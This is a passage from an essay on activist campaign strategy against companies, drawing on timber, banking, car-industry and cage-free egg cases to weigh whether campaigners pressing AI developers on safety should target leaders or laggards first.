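But a company can answer bad publicity with good publicity. McDonnell and King counted press releases about charity, the environment, diversity and similar causes in the six months before and after each boycott began. The average rose from 2.42 to 3.37 per company, or about 39%, while other press releases stayed roughly level. None of the releases mentioned the boycott. The increase was larger when the boycott got more coverage, when the company had a higher reputation, and when it had already made many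 claims about its good works. However, companies with both a high reputation and a long record of such claims were less inclined to respond, presumably because they felt protected. McDonnell and King call this buffering.

Anthropic has a strong reputation and has spent years describing its commitment to safety, so it may be the kind of company that feels protected. The parallel is loose, because a press release about a donation is much easier to produce than a safety policy. Still, campaigners who press a leader should expect it to respond partly with more talk about how responsible it is, so their demand should be specific enough that talk cannot satisfy it.

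Pressure can also make a leading company say less about its good practices. *Green hush* describes a study of 18 years of data on thousands of companies in connection with the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, which recognises the top 10% of companies in a range of industries. Companies facing boycotts or protests became less likely to publicise that they were in the index. Pressuring the leader first depends on rivals seeing what it does. If an AI developer concludes that advertising its safeguards invites attack, it may keep them but stop publicising them, leaving rivals with less to copy.

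*A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, a study of 300 large companies between 1993 and 2009, argues that companies under constant attack defend themselves by adopting formal ways of managing social issues. These give independent monitors more power and make the company more accountable, so it becomes more receptive to later challenges. A company might also use its experience with activists to resist them. Either way, a failed campaign against a laggard may change the next group's odds of success, so one round of campaigning is a poor test of the strategy.

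### Whose concession others copy

The most relevant evidence on whether practices spread between companies comes from domestic-partner benefits, the health insurance and other benefits that employers extend to employees' unmarried partners, including same-sex partners. Many American companies considered these benefits controversial in the 1990s. By June 2006, 253 of the Fortune 500 offered them to same-sex partners, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Gay Rights Group Proclaims Workplace Milestone* (2006). The Los Angeles Times' *More Firms Offer Benefits to Gay Couples* noted that the number had doubled in six years, even though voters and lawmakers in 45 states had registered opposition to gay marriage.

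Briscoe and Safford (2008), in *The Nixon-in-China Effect*, used data on large companies' adoption of domestic partner benefits to study how a contentious practice spreads from the first targets of activism to the mainstream. They found that companies known to resist activists were especially influential. The title refers to the idea that Richard Nixon could open relations with communist China because nobody suspected him of sympathy for communism. *Do women advance equity* (2016) explains that when a company known to resist activists adopts a policy, others learn that the policy is no longer controversial, whereas adoption by a company with a progressive reputation shows them only that progressive companies like it.

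This is the best empirical support for approaching a difficult company first. In the earlier spillover illustration, the hard-to-persuade laggard was the better choice only if its concession spread more than four times as far as the leader's. Briscoe and Safford's result is consistent with the laggard's concession spreading farther, but gives no reason to expect a fourfold difference among AI developers.

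The finding is also about hard targets, which are not always laggards. Campaigners who want to use the Nixon effect need a target that is known for its resistance and whose judgement other companies respect. If rivals regard a company as erratic, it could adopt a safeguard without persuading them.

Timing also complicates the finding. Resistant companies are likely to adopt a practice late, when it is already becoming normal, so some of the adoptions that follow theirs might have happened anyway. Other factors also influenced adoption. *Do women advance equity* cites research showing that companies were more likely to adopt gay-friendly policies if their home states had anti-discrimination laws. *Effects of Movements and Opportunities on the Adoption of Same-Sex Partner Health Benefits* found that companies with an organised group of gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender employees adopted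 the benefits at a higher rate. Companies that compete for the same recruits may also change at about the same time without paying much attention to each other.

Newer research on a similar benefit supports a mixture of these causes. Ghosh (2021) studied whether and when 456 Fortune 500 companies began covering health care related to gender transition between 2008 and 2017. Activists had made this coverage a requirement for good standing in a corporate ranking. Outside pressure from the movement largely explained the early adoptions, while later ones owed more to employees' activism and to imitation. This suggests that companies copy each other mostly after campaigners have persuaded the first few. Because the study looked at when companies adopted the benefit, it doesn't show whether others are more likely to copy a resistant company than a sympathetic one.

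The way campaigners win a concession also affects whether it spreads. *Social Activism and Practice Diffusion* (Briscoe, Gupta and Anner, 2015) uses student campaigns against sweatshop labour at American universities to examine how activists' tactics against one organisation affect others they have not targeted. In a plain-language account, *For activists, disruption gains attention, but education changes minds*, Briscoe and Gupta (2016) write that disruption makes people notice an issue, while evidence persuades them. Other universities can attribute a policy change to a sit-in if it follows one, but they have more reason to think the policy is good if the university adopted it after studying the evidence.

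These two findings are hard to combine. A concession would spread best if a resistant company made it because the evidence was convincing. But resistant companies are the most likely to need disruption, and a visibly forced concession is weaker evidence that the practice has merit. Rivals may still copy it out of fear, at least those that expect to be targeted next. Leader-first campaigners have an easier time, because a company that already takes the problem seriously is more likely to respond to an argument.

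### From hundreds of companies to about ten

Researchers can separate influence from luck with several hundred companies, but mostly cannot with ten. Suppose eight developers have yet to adopt a practice, and each has a 20% chance of adopting it in a given year without any influence from the others. By chance alone, three or more will adopt it in about one year out of five. If a rival's concession doubled each developer's chance, the expected number would rise from 1.6 to 3.2, so even a large effect would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 400 companies, the same doubling would raise the expected number from 80 to 160, and chance would rarely move the total by more than about 16. Studies of AI developers therefore have to rely more on the timing and wording of individual adoptions, and on the behaviour of companies that nobody pressed.

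Unlike most Fortune 500 companies, AI developers compete with one another, so rivals can gain by not copying an expensive concession. The staff benefits in the studies were also easy to describe and relatively easy to check, because an employee's partner either had insurance or did not. The closest equivalents in AI are cheap practices that outsiders can verify, such as publishing a safety framework. The studies are a much weaker guide to whether rivals would follow a company that delayed a model.

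AI safety practices could also spread faster than domestic-partner benefits did, because they involve ten companies that watch each other closely rather than 500 that don't. Domestic-partner benefits took six years to double their reach, which would be far too slow for campaigners who expect dangerous capabilities within a few years. Meta followed Anthropic on scaling policies after 17 months, which was quicker but still long enough for several generations of models.

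The Nixon effect also depends on there being undecided companies to influence. In the Fortune 500, hundreds of conventional employers were waiting to see whether the benefit was respectable. An industry of ten companies has perhaps four or five in that position, and they already know a great deal about each other's motives. A concession from Meta, a large established company with investors and regulators to satisfy, might reassure them more than one from xAI, even if xAI's practices were worse.

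## Rainforest Action Network: one company at a time in timber, banking and cars

Rainforest Action Network (RAN), an environmental group in San Francisco, spent the decade after 1997 pressing companies in three industries, mostly one company at a time. Baron and Diermeier put its annual budget at $2 million to $2.5 million, and it expected each campaign to cost about $1 million a year for three to five years. RAN could afford few campaigns at once, so it needed other companies to follow the ones that gave in. Retailers and the biggest banks largely followed, loggers were slower, and car makers did not follow.

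| Company | Pressure began | Outcome | Time held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinko's | By 1997 | Agreed | Gave way quickly |
| Home Depot | 1997 | Agreed in August 1999 | About two years |
| Lowe's | August 1999 | Agreed by late October 1999 | Under two months |
| Boise Cascade | 2000 | Agreed in part in March 2002, more fully in September 2003 | About three years |
| Weyerhaeuser | About 2003 | No agreement; its supplier withdrew in June 2008 | Never gave way |
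| Citigroup | April 2000 | Truce in April 2003, policy in January 2004 | Three years |
| Bank of America | January 2004 | Policy in May 2004 | Four months |
| JP Morgan Chase | January 2004 | Policy in April 2005 | Fifteen months |
| Ford | 2003 | No agreement; RAN widened the campaign in January 2007 | Never gave way |

### Timber: shops first, then loggers

RAN's early forest campaigns tried to save particular places, but the logging moved elsewhere. *Felling the Lumbering Giants* (Krill, 2001) gives examples from the group's work on old-growth forests (ancient forests that loggers have barely touched). After a campaign for California's Headwaters redwoods succeeded, buyers turned to red cedar from British Columbia. When a logging company agreed to spare one part of British Columbia, it moved further north. By 1997 RAN had decided to target demand by pressing the shops that sold the wood.

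Shops also had public brands, which the timber companies lacked. Kinko's, a chain of copy shops, decided that RAN's demands matched its own environmental policies and quickly agreed to them. RAN then turned to Home Depot, the largest home improvement retailer. In a statement published by the World Rainforest Movement (1997), RAN explained that the trade watched Home Depot closely, and that the company professed a commitment to the environment despite a long history of broken promises. That professed commitment made Home Depot easier to pressure.

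Home Depot still held out for about two years, through more than 600 demonstrations. The head of Home Depot Canada told RAN that she had ignored the protests until an activist in a bear costume attached himself to the rafters of a Toronto store. On 26 August 1999 the company agreed to stop selling wood from endangered forests by the end of 2002.

RAN immediately contacted Home Depot's ten largest competitors. Within two months Lowe's, the biggest of them, promised a stronger and faster policy than Home Depot's, before anyone had demonstrated against it. RAN had prepared advertisements against Lowe's aimed at women, who made most home remodelling decisions according to its data, but never had to run them. Press releases from August 2000, reposted in *Forests Victory with Lowe's* (Liss, 2000), gave the details. Lowe's immediately banned wood from British Columbia's Great Bear Rainforest and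 gave preference to wood certified by the Forest Stewardship Council, a body that most environmentalists trusted.

Six more of the top ten retailers had agreed by early 2001, some of them only after protests. The two largest home builders gave in a week before a planned day of action. Krill was a RAN organiser and had an interest in crediting the campaign, but the timing supports her account. Companies that gave in after a rival did, and just before their own turn, probably feared being next. IKEA's case is less clear. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Good wood' labeling* reported that it too signed up within a year of Home Depot, but European buyers had been demanding certified wood for years.

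RAN then turned to the loggers. Boise Cascade was the largest logger of old growth in the United States and sold much of its output to other businesses, so RAN pressured its customers. L.L. Bean, the University of Notre Dame and Kinko's stopped buying Boise Cascade's paper. RAN was now using Kinko's, the first company to concede, to put pressure on one of the last.

In March 2002 Boise said it would stop cutting trees more than 200 years old in untouched areas of at least 5,000 acres. According to Notre Dame News' *Timber company reduces cutting of old growth trees*, Boise's spokesman thought scarcity had probably influenced the decision more than lost customers had, since old growth was less than 1% of the business. This first concession from a hard target therefore cost the company little. In September 2003 Boise went further and extended the policy to its suppliers and to wood from abroad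 (Stonington 2003, *Timber Giant Leads Loggers Toward Sustainability*).

Other loggers thought Boise had made a mistake. A spokesman for Roseburg Forest Products, which still cut old trees, said that compromise brought "at best" a "temporary deferral of pressure". He had a point, and Boise's dealings with RAN show the hold-up problem in practice. In a message that gbarry (2002) circulated, Boise was already complaining that RAN's demand for records tracing wood to its source had not been in the original set. In January 2008 RAN targeted Boise again, this time over pulp from the land of the Grassy Narrows First Nation in Ontario. Rainforest Action Network's *The Old Growth Campaign Victory* counts 34 protests at the end of that month, and by the end of February Boise had agreed to stop buying the pulp.

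Weyerhaeuser, the world's largest lumber company, never gave in, though two grocery chains, Wild Oats and Trader Joe's, stopped using its paper bags and protesters climbed onto the roof of a house that one of its subsidiaries was selling. The campaign ended in June 2008 because AbitibiBowater, which logged the Grassy Narrows land and supplied Weyerhaeuser, pulled out. Rainforest Action Network (RAN) acknowledged that this would force Weyerhaeuser to stop buying wood from the area. The community had been blockading a logging road since 2002, and AbitibiBowater's chief executive also said the industry had unused wood available elsewhere, so RAN's pressure on Weyerhaeuser was at most one of several causes of the withdrawal.

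It is unclear how well the retailers kept their promises. By almost all accounts, dozens of companies had kept theirs as of 2002. But Krill worried that retailers would redefine "endangered" to exclude their main suppliers' forests, and two were already claiming that the Great Bear Rainforest did not qualify. In 2008 RAN was planning to review the commitments by Home Depot and Lowe's. It was also reconsidering its support for the Forest Stewardship Council, according to Krill in *Rainforest Action Network's Old Growth campaign is entering a new phase*.

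### Banking: Citigroup and the banks after it

RAN aimed from the start to influence Citigroup and eventually all lenders (Baron and Yurday 2004, *Anatomy of a Corporate Campaign Rainforest Action Network and Citigroup (A)*). Citigroup was the largest bank in project finance, which is lending for a particular pipeline, mine or power station. It also had millions of cardholders and a public image to protect.

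RAN wrote to Citigroup on 13 April 2000. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Rainforest Action Network defends forests, climate against Citigroup, 2000-2004*, the bank met with RAN for the next two years without committing to anything, while students cut up their credit cards and schoolchildren sent the chief executive valentines. The campaign's manager, Ilyse Hogue, said the turning point came in the summer of 2002, when the Enron and Grubman scandals had left the bank open to criticism. In April 2003 RAN launched television advertisements in which Susan Sarandon and other actors urged customers to destroy their cards. According to *Citigroup Yields to Pressure from Environmentalists* (Lobe, 2003), the two sides reached a truce one week later.

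The policy took nine more months to write. Citigroup agreed not to finance logging in tropical forests, to examine projects in vulnerable areas more closely, and to report greenhouse gas emissions from the power projects it financed. RAN announced at the same time that it had written to ten other American financial institutions. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Green Finance Campaign Bags Citigroup* reported that RAN used the letters to challenge them to "meet or beat" Citigroup's policy.

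Bank of America did so in May 2004. Baron and Diermeier say it conceded immediately, but the first letters had been sent four months earlier. The terms required an independent check on logging in old-growth forests outside the tropics, according to 3BL Media's *NGO uses Citigroup as lever for change*. JP Morgan Chase followed in April 2005 and went further still. It became the first private bank to state a preference for wood certified by the Forest Stewardship Council, and it agreed to count the cost of carbon pollution when it analysed power projects, according to Friends of the Earth US's *JP MorganChase joins efforts to curb global warming* (2005).

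RAN deliberately asked each successive target in an industry to do more than the one before, so a company that waited could expect greater demands. JP Morgan Chase still waited, which suggests that the prospect of greater demands does not always outweigh the hope of avoiding them altogether.

The scandals could instead explain all three concessions. A *Wall Street Journal* columnist argued that after three years of scandal the big banks had neither the courage nor the credibility to resist RAN. Baron and Diermeier reply, correctly, that RAN had started its campaign two years before the scandals became public, but Citigroup resisted throughout those two years and gave way only afterwards. If the scandals weakened several banks, those banks could have conceded in much the same sequence without influencing one another. Shareholders were also pressing JP Morgan Chase, and two investor groups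 withdrew a resolution when the policy came out.

The banks promised less than RAN wanted. In 2004 Citigroup promised to report emissions and invest more in clean energy, but did not promise to stop financing fossil fuels. In 2011 RAN complained that Citigroup had raised $34 billion for coal and oil companies in 2010.

### Why a company that concedes wants company

After Citigroup gave in, its chief executive, Charles Prince, offered to call Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase and urge them to make similar changes. RAN accepted the offer.

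Prince had a commercial reason to make it. If Citigroup would lend to a pipeline company only if the company surveyed the forest and consulted the people who live there, the company could avoid the expense by borrowing from Bank of America, and Citigroup would lose the fees. If Bank of America set the same conditions, the borrower would gain nothing by leaving. Citigroup, which had just given in to RAN, therefore wanted RAN to win the same conditions from other banks.

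This works better for conditions than for bans. A bank that refuses to finance tropical logging loses that business whatever its rivals do, although it may still prefer that they not profit from it. It is hard to tell how much Prince's offer mattered, because Bank of America already had RAN's letter and had watched Citigroup get three years of bad publicity.

Other companies that conceded to RAN then helped it in similar ways. Lowe's pressed its suppliers and governments to negotiate with environmentalists, and JP Morgan Chase agreed to arrange meetings with other financial institutions to argue for lower emissions. Anthropic's proposed law on independent evaluators would serve the same interest by imposing on rivals a burden that Anthropic has already accepted.

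### Standards the industries wrote for themselves

Companies that expect a campaign can also agree on a common standard, which spares them from bidding one another up. Baron and Diermeier interpret the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which the American forest industry's trade association runs, as a response of this kind. More than 90% of the industry's members took part. (The initiative dates from the mid-1990s, so it answered the wider protests against logging and not the Home Depot campaign in particular.)

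Krill thought it far weaker than what RAN wanted. She objected that the association's members set the rules themselves and automatically counted as complying with them. Many retailers that had made commitments to RAN did not seek the industry's label, but Centex and 84 Lumber listed it as equal to Forest Stewardship Council certification. A company that treated the two as equal could keep its promise to buy certified wood while its suppliers changed much less than the Council's certification would have required.

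The banks' equivalent was the Equator Principles, which Citigroup, ABN Amro, Barclays and WestLB drew up in 2003. Signatories promise to follow the environmental and social standards of the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, when they finance projects. Citigroup cited the principles that April as evidence that it was already improving. RAN was not satisfied, and Hogue told Democracy Now! that the public lenders' standards were "not enough" (*Rainforest Action Network Declares Victory As Citigroup Agrees To Adopt New Environmental*, 2004). Critics also accused some signatories of checking projects too lightly before lending (Roner, *JP Morgan's Green-Lending Policy*).

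Still, the weaker standard spread further. By May 2005, about 30 banks had adopted the Equator Principles, including some, such as Barclays, that were not on RAN's list of ten, while three had agreed policies with RAN. The principles did not protect Citigroup from RAN's stronger demand, and it had to go beyond them within a year. JP Morgan Chase later adopted them with a lower size threshold and applied them to more kinds of financing. In banking, then, the industry's standard became a minimum that RAN could build on.

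### Ford: a soft target that did not give way

RAN chose Ford over General Motors for its climate campaign, although General Motors had opposed climate action more strongly. Ford's brand was easier to attack because the company sold mainly under one famous name, while General Motors sold under nine. Ford's chief executive, Bill Ford, had a reputation as an environmentalist. Several other groups were already pressing the company, and it had the worst fuel economy of the American car makers. Ford was both a soft target and a laggard, so if targeting soft companies first works anywhere, it should have worked here.

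In 2000 Ford had pledged to improve the fuel economy of its sport utility vehicles by 25% within five years. General Motors and Chrysler promised to match or exceed that improvement, according to AlterNet's *The Broken Promise of Bill Ford Jr* (2003). Ford's competitors were quick to match it, but only with promises, and Ford abandoned its own when demand for large vehicles surged.

RAN and another group, Global Exchange, planned their first protests for Ford's centenary in June 2003. They demanded an average of 50 miles per gallon by 2010, compared with a federal standard for passenger cars of about 28 at the time (The Auto Channel, 2003). They later blockaded dealerships. In 2005 Ford promised to build 250,000 hybrid cars by 2010, but dropped the promise nine months later, according to Jumpstart Ford's *Ford Renegs on Hybrid Car Promise* (2006). The campaigners noted that a rating agency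 had just downgraded Ford's credit for relying too heavily on poorly performing SUVs. They took this as proof that Ford needed to change, but it also left Ford with less money to do so.

In January 2007, after more than three years of targeting Ford alone without winning the concession they sought, RAN and its allies added General Motors and Toyota to the campaign and renamed it Freedom From Oil. The campaign's director told The Auto Channel (2007) that she still believed Ford had the most to gain. Ford was "unfazed", according to WardsAuto's *Green Groups Target Toyota Tundra*, and a spokeswoman said the company would keep doing what it had been doing.

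RAN had probably mistaken Ford for an easy target because its chief executive was sympathetic. Boise could give up old growth and lose less than 1% of its business, and Home Depot could buy different wood. Ford would have had to remake nearly everything it sold, while customers were still buying the large vehicles that RAN objected to. Campaigners who expect Anthropic to slow down because Dario Amodei shares their worries are making a similar inference.

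Investors including the state of Connecticut did get something from Ford. In April 2008 they dropped their own campaign after Ford set out how it would cut emissions from new vehicles by 30% by 2020 (*Ford Wins Over Critics With Greenhouse Pledge*, Planet Ark, 2008). RAN had demanded much more. Congress had also raised fuel-economy standards the previous December, so Ford would have had to improve its vehicles anyway.

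## The cage-free egg pledges of 2015 and 2016

In 2015 and 2016 most of the largest egg buyers in the United States promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Nearly nine in ten American laying hens then lived in cages, mostly battery cages, which stand in stacked rows inside a barn and give each bird less than half a square foot of floor. A cage-free hen usually still lives in a crowded barn, but she can walk around, perch and spread her wings.

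More than 200 companies made the pledge, including all of the 25 largest grocers and 16 of the 20 largest fast-food chains, according to Open Philanthropy's *Why Are the US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?* Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker that gave $3 million to four of the groups behind the campaigns. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that the pledges would affect about 225 million hens, roughly 70% of the non-organic flock. Earlier pledges had covered less than 5%. The increase took about two years, so the egg pledges spread much faster than domestic-partner benefits had.

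### The order of the pledges

Campaigners had won cage-free pledges before 2015, mostly from companies at the edge of the market. According to *The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards* (Mendez and Peacock, 2023), three natural-food grocers, Whole Foods, Wild Oats and Earth Fare, made theirs in 2005. Sodexo and Aramark, which run canteens for universities, hospitals and offices, promised in 2012 and 2013 to buy cage-free eggs in the shell, but left out the liquid egg that kitchens buy in bulk.

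Sodexo extended its cage-free promise to liquid egg on 19 February 2015. Aramark followed on 12 March and Compass, the largest of the three caterers, on 16 March. These dates come from *The Food Industry's Cage-Free Future*, a list of major companies' pledges that runs to late March 2016. Brulliard (2016) reports in *How eggs became a victory for the animal welfare movement* that campaigners regarded Sodexo's decision as the catalyst.

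McDonald's, the country's largest egg buyer, pledged on 9 September 2015 to switch nearly 16,000 restaurants to cage-free eggs within ten years. Starbucks followed on 1 October, Taco Bell on 16 November, Subway on 28 December, Wendy's on 4 January 2016 and the owner of Burger King on 1 February.

Supermarkets pledged last, and Costco was the only big grocer to do so in 2015. Matthew Prescott of the Humane Society of the United States called the rest "the final frontier" in an NPR report carried by WGBH (2015). Target pledged on 20 January 2016, Albertsons on 1 March, Kroger and Delhaize on 2 March, and Aldi on 10 March. *Cage-free in the US*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, dates Walmart's pledge to April and Publix's to July.

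Counting the dated pledges on the list gives this pace:

| Month | Caterers | Restaurants | Manufacturers | Shops | Hotels and cruise lines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| March | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| April | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| May to August | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| September | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| October | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
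| November | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| December | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| January 2016 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| February | 0 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 15 |
| March | 0 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 16 |

The list covers only some companies, and its dates are not always those of the first announcement. It dates General Mills's pledge to November 2015, for example, while CNNMoney's *Cage-free eggs cracked these corporate shells* dates it to July. A joint announcement by Canadian grocers counts once here, and egg producers are left out.

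Open Philanthropy describes a plan in which campaigners targeted caterers first, then fast food, then manufacturers, then grocers, so that companies in each industry felt pressure to keep up with their peers. The pledge dates match that order for caterers and grocers, but restaurants and manufacturers mostly pledged at the same time, in the six months after McDonald's did.

The later pledges were also weaker than the first ones. All five companies that pledged between February and April 2015 set deadlines of 2020 or earlier, and Compass chose 2019 after Sodexo and Aramark had chosen 2020. McDonald's then gave itself ten years. Taco Bell tried to outdo McDonald's by promising to finish by the end of 2016, but few others followed, and 11 of the 16 announcements in March 2016 set a deadline of 2025 or later. Supermarkets may well need longer than canteens to convert their supply, but most latecomers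 still seem to have looked for the slowest timetable that a respectable company had already set without much criticism. Some also hedged. Albertsons was "working with its suppliers toward a goal", and Trader Joe's would finish sooner than 2025 if market conditions allowed.

### Why Whole Foods had no followers and McDonald's had dozens

No large conventional grocer made a full pledge in the ten years after Whole Foods did. Prescott told NPR that many companies had had the issue "on their docket for 10 to 12 years", but that no major player had committed until McDonald's. Rivals could attribute Whole Foods' policy to its unusual customers, who already paid extra for their food, but they couldn't explain McDonald's pledge that way.

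This looks like the Nixon effect that Briscoe and Safford found for domestic-partner benefits, except that McDonald's, though big and conventional, was hardly known for resisting animal welfare groups. It had already promised to stop buying pork from pigs bred in gestation crates, stalls too narrow for a sow to turn round in. So the influential example came from a company at the centre of the industry that was neither the leader on animal welfare nor the worst laggard.

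A lull in campaigning is a simpler explanation for part of the ten-year delay. In 2011 the Humane Society made a deal with United Egg Producers, the industry's trade association, to lobby together for a national law requiring larger cages. Campaigners then largely stopped pressing companies about hens until Congress rejected the law and the deal collapsed in 2014.

The early pledges also helped in building supply, though this was not apparent at the time. Burger King and the pancake chain IHOP had agreed to buy 2% to 5% of their eggs cage-free, and Open Philanthropy says this led their suppliers to build some cage-free barns, which made larger orders easier to fill later. A leader's concession can help its rivals years later by creating a supply they can buy from, even if none of them copies it right away.

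### Why companies gave way so quickly

Switching to cage-free eggs was cheap for each buyer. According to Brulliard, campaigners pointed to studies that put the extra production cost at 12 to 15 cents a dozen, although an industry-backed study put it at 36%. McDonald's used about 2 billion eggs a year. On the campaigners' figures, it would have paid an extra $20 million to $25 million a year, or around $1,400 per restaurant, if farmers passed on only their own costs. It also had ten years before it had to pay the full amount.

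The industry as a whole faced a much larger bill. Mendez and Peacock cite analysts who put the cost of the transition at $30 to $40 a hen, which comes to roughly $7 billion to $9 billion for 225 million hens. Egg producers, not food companies, had to raise that money, and they could borrow against orders from dozens of customers.

Several large producers had already decided to build without cages. Marcus Rust, head of Rose Acre Farms, which had about 25 million hens, said in March 2015 that his company had decided about 18 months earlier. That was well before Sodexo's announcement. Rembrandt Foods made cage-free its standard in October 2015, and Michael Foods said in December that it was working with customers to convert. Prescott argued that the grocers had little excuse left, because the biggest producers were eliminating cages and cage-free eggs would not be hard to find.

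Campaigners also kept the demand simple by asking every company to go 100% cage-free by a fixed date. Companies had previously faced different demands from different groups, but most of the major farm animal groups now agreed, for the first time, to press on a single issue. A shared demand eases the hold-up problem, because one concession satisfies all the groups.

In 2016 campaigners launched a separate commitment on chickens raised for meat, with five requirements, including more space for the birds. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* counts more than 1,000 cage-free pledges due in 2025 and over 350 chicken pledges due in 2026, the most common deadline for each type. The comparison is rough because the newer campaign has had less time, but it suggests that a longer, more expensive list of demands spreads more slowly, even when the same groups press the same kind of company.

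Before a campaign, the groups tried to meet the company and describe exactly what they were about to do, and Open Philanthropy says many companies agreed once they had seen the plan. Lewis Bollard, who ran its grants for farm animals, told Brulliard that the Humane League succeeded by "going one company at a time", much as Rainforest Action Network had done with banks, and by making clear that it would not stop. The Humane League had 42 employees and had learned its methods by pressuring college dining halls. Costco refused to talk, and in 2015 several groups targeted it with protests, petitions, newspaper advertisements, a shareholder resolution and undercover film from one of its suppliers. It gave in that December.

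Most companies that pledged never faced a public campaign. Mendez and Peacock counted pledges and public campaigns in 44 countries up to 2018. The most pledges in any one country, presumably the United States, was 416, while the most public campaigns in any one country was 89. Many of the other companies gave way in private talks or acted on their own initiative.

The pledges built on about 15 years of earlier work. Activists had repeatedly filmed inside egg farms, and some of the footage reached national television. Student campaigns had persuaded universities to change the eggs they served, which put pressure on the caterers that ran their kitchens. More than 60 food companies had made promises about gestation crates since 2012. In 2008 Californians voted for a law giving hens room to turn around and stretch their wings, and from 1 January 2015 the state applied the rule to all eggs sold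 there. McDonald's restaurants in Britain were already cage-free. After the company promoted its British head to run the whole business, British campaigners approached him, and Open Philanthropy thinks this contributed to the American pledge.

### Campaigners, shoppers or bird flu

Bollard is confident that companies would not have pledged without the campaigns, but he was trying to explain the success and did not argue this point in detail. As a funder, he also had an interest in believing it. He was more modest about his own grants, writing that much or all of the success may have been inevitable after the early pledges. The dates support this, since *Cage-free in the US* puts the first grant in February 2016, and 41 of the 72 pledges in the table came before that month.

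Cage-free eggs cost about three times as much as ordinary ones in 2016 and had less than 10% of the market. Shoppers' behaviour therefore gives little support to the egg-industry analysts who told Brulliard that companies were responding to consumer demand.

A columnist at WATTAgNet, a poultry industry trade publication, didn't believe the consumer explanation either. The columnist argued that eggs are a small part of the cost of most finished foods, so multinationals decided the saving from cages "wasn't worth the bother" of dealing with activists or stocking two sets of eggs. The columnist also wondered whether McDonald's would have pledged if its sales had been stronger or if it had not been about to launch all-day breakfast. The columnist had no wish to flatter the campaigners, but by this explanation they still deserve most of the credit. A company that agrees because refusing is more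 trouble than it's worth has responded to a threat as Baron and Diermeier's model predicts. The columnist is less reliable on the order of events, saying that multinational food manufacturers gave way before the fast-food chains. Unilever did pledge early, but Kellogg and Nestlé pledged after McDonald's.

Egg prices are a more serious rival explanation. Bird flu struck American poultry from December 2014 to June 2015 and killed 12% of the egg-laying flock, counting birds that farmers had to destroy. Prices of ordinary eggs reached record highs, the price gap between ordinary and cage-free eggs narrowed, and more shoppers bought cage-free. Mendez and Peacock cite research suggesting that producers who had to restock anyway may have used the chance to build cage-free barns. That could have made it easier for McDonald's to commit in September. But the outbreak is very unlikely to have prompted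 Sodexo's announcement, which came in the third month of bird flu, after years of campaigning at universities. Mendez and Peacock found no meaningful effect of bird flu on cage-free housing across the 44 countries they studied.

California's law might also have pushed many companies at once, in which case the pledges were not a cascade. But the law allowed "enriched" cages, which are larger and have perches and nests, and some farmers complied by installing them. Egg producers were becoming more open to these cages in 2015. The companies could have promised to meet the California standard everywhere, at lower cost, but they promised to give up cages altogether, as the campaigners had asked.

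The timing alone doesn't show that the companies influenced each other. Campaigners were approaching many companies at once, so three caterers might have announced within a month because their separate talks happened to finish then. But the jump from one or two pledges a month to a dozen began after McDonald's pledged and before the big grants arrived, so a sudden increase in campaigners' resources can't explain it. The jump probably came from imitation and from companies' fear of being the last in their sector without a pledge.

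### From promises to hens

Mendez and Peacock tested whether the pledges increased the share of hens living cage-free by comparing how that share changed within each country from 2006 to 2018 as companies there made more pledges. They accounted for cage bans and bird flu, and found no sign that a growing supply of cage-free eggs was itself prompting the pledges. Each additional pledge in a country was associated with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the cage-free share, with a likely range of 0.01 to 0.06. For Canada's 16 pledges in 2017, that works out to 0.56 points, or nearly 147,000 hens.

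They place moderate confidence in the result. Their method counts a promise from a small chain the same as one from Walmart, because nobody publishes figures on how many eggs each company buys. Multiplying 416 pledges by 0.035 gives 14.6 points, which is implausibly large for the United States, where only 17.8% of hens were cage-free at the end of 2018 and much of that share predated the pledges. In an earlier model, a researcher named Sarek attributed 2.1 to 10 points to American pledges by 2018. The paper also discloses a relationship between the Humane League and the organisations its authors are affiliated with. Still, it is better evidence than campaigners usually have, because it measures how hens are housed rather than what companies announce.

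Most deadlines fell after the study ended. Fusaro's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled* (2025), citing figures from animal groups, reports that companies worldwide had met 92% of the pledges due by the end of 2024, but that North America had the lowest rate of any region, at 77%. McDonald's finished in the United States in 2023, two years early, according to Sustainable Food Business. Bollard's *Crunch time for cage-free* (Open Philanthropy, 2025) reports that Walmart, Kroger and Target had backed away from their 2025 pledges and that Albertsons had quietly deleted its promise to reach 100%. Kroger missed the deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. Among manufacturers, Campbell's and Hershey kept their pledges, while Flowers Foods and Land O'Lakes removed their policies, according to The Humane League's *As Cage-Free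 Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026). The share of American hens living cage-free rose from 12.7% at the end of 2015 to 46.4% in March 2026, according to USDA's *Egg Markets Overview* (2026). At the end of 2025, about 120 million non-organic hens were cage-free, a little over half of the 225 million that the pledges were supposed to reach.

Some of that progress came from law. Seven states now ban the sale of eggs from caged hens, and Bollard thinks these bans may be the main reason even the laggards have reached at least 25%.

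Supermarkets pledged last and have done worst, for a reason the WATTAgNet columnist had identified. Diners don't choose the egg in a breakfast sandwich, so McDonald's could switch without relying on them to pick cage-free. Supermarkets sell caged and cage-free eggs side by side, and most shoppers pick the cheaper kind. Kroger blamed its customers for its poor progress. Bollard answers that Kroger promised to stop selling caged eggs, not to wait for demand to fall, and that Costco and Amazon have stopped.

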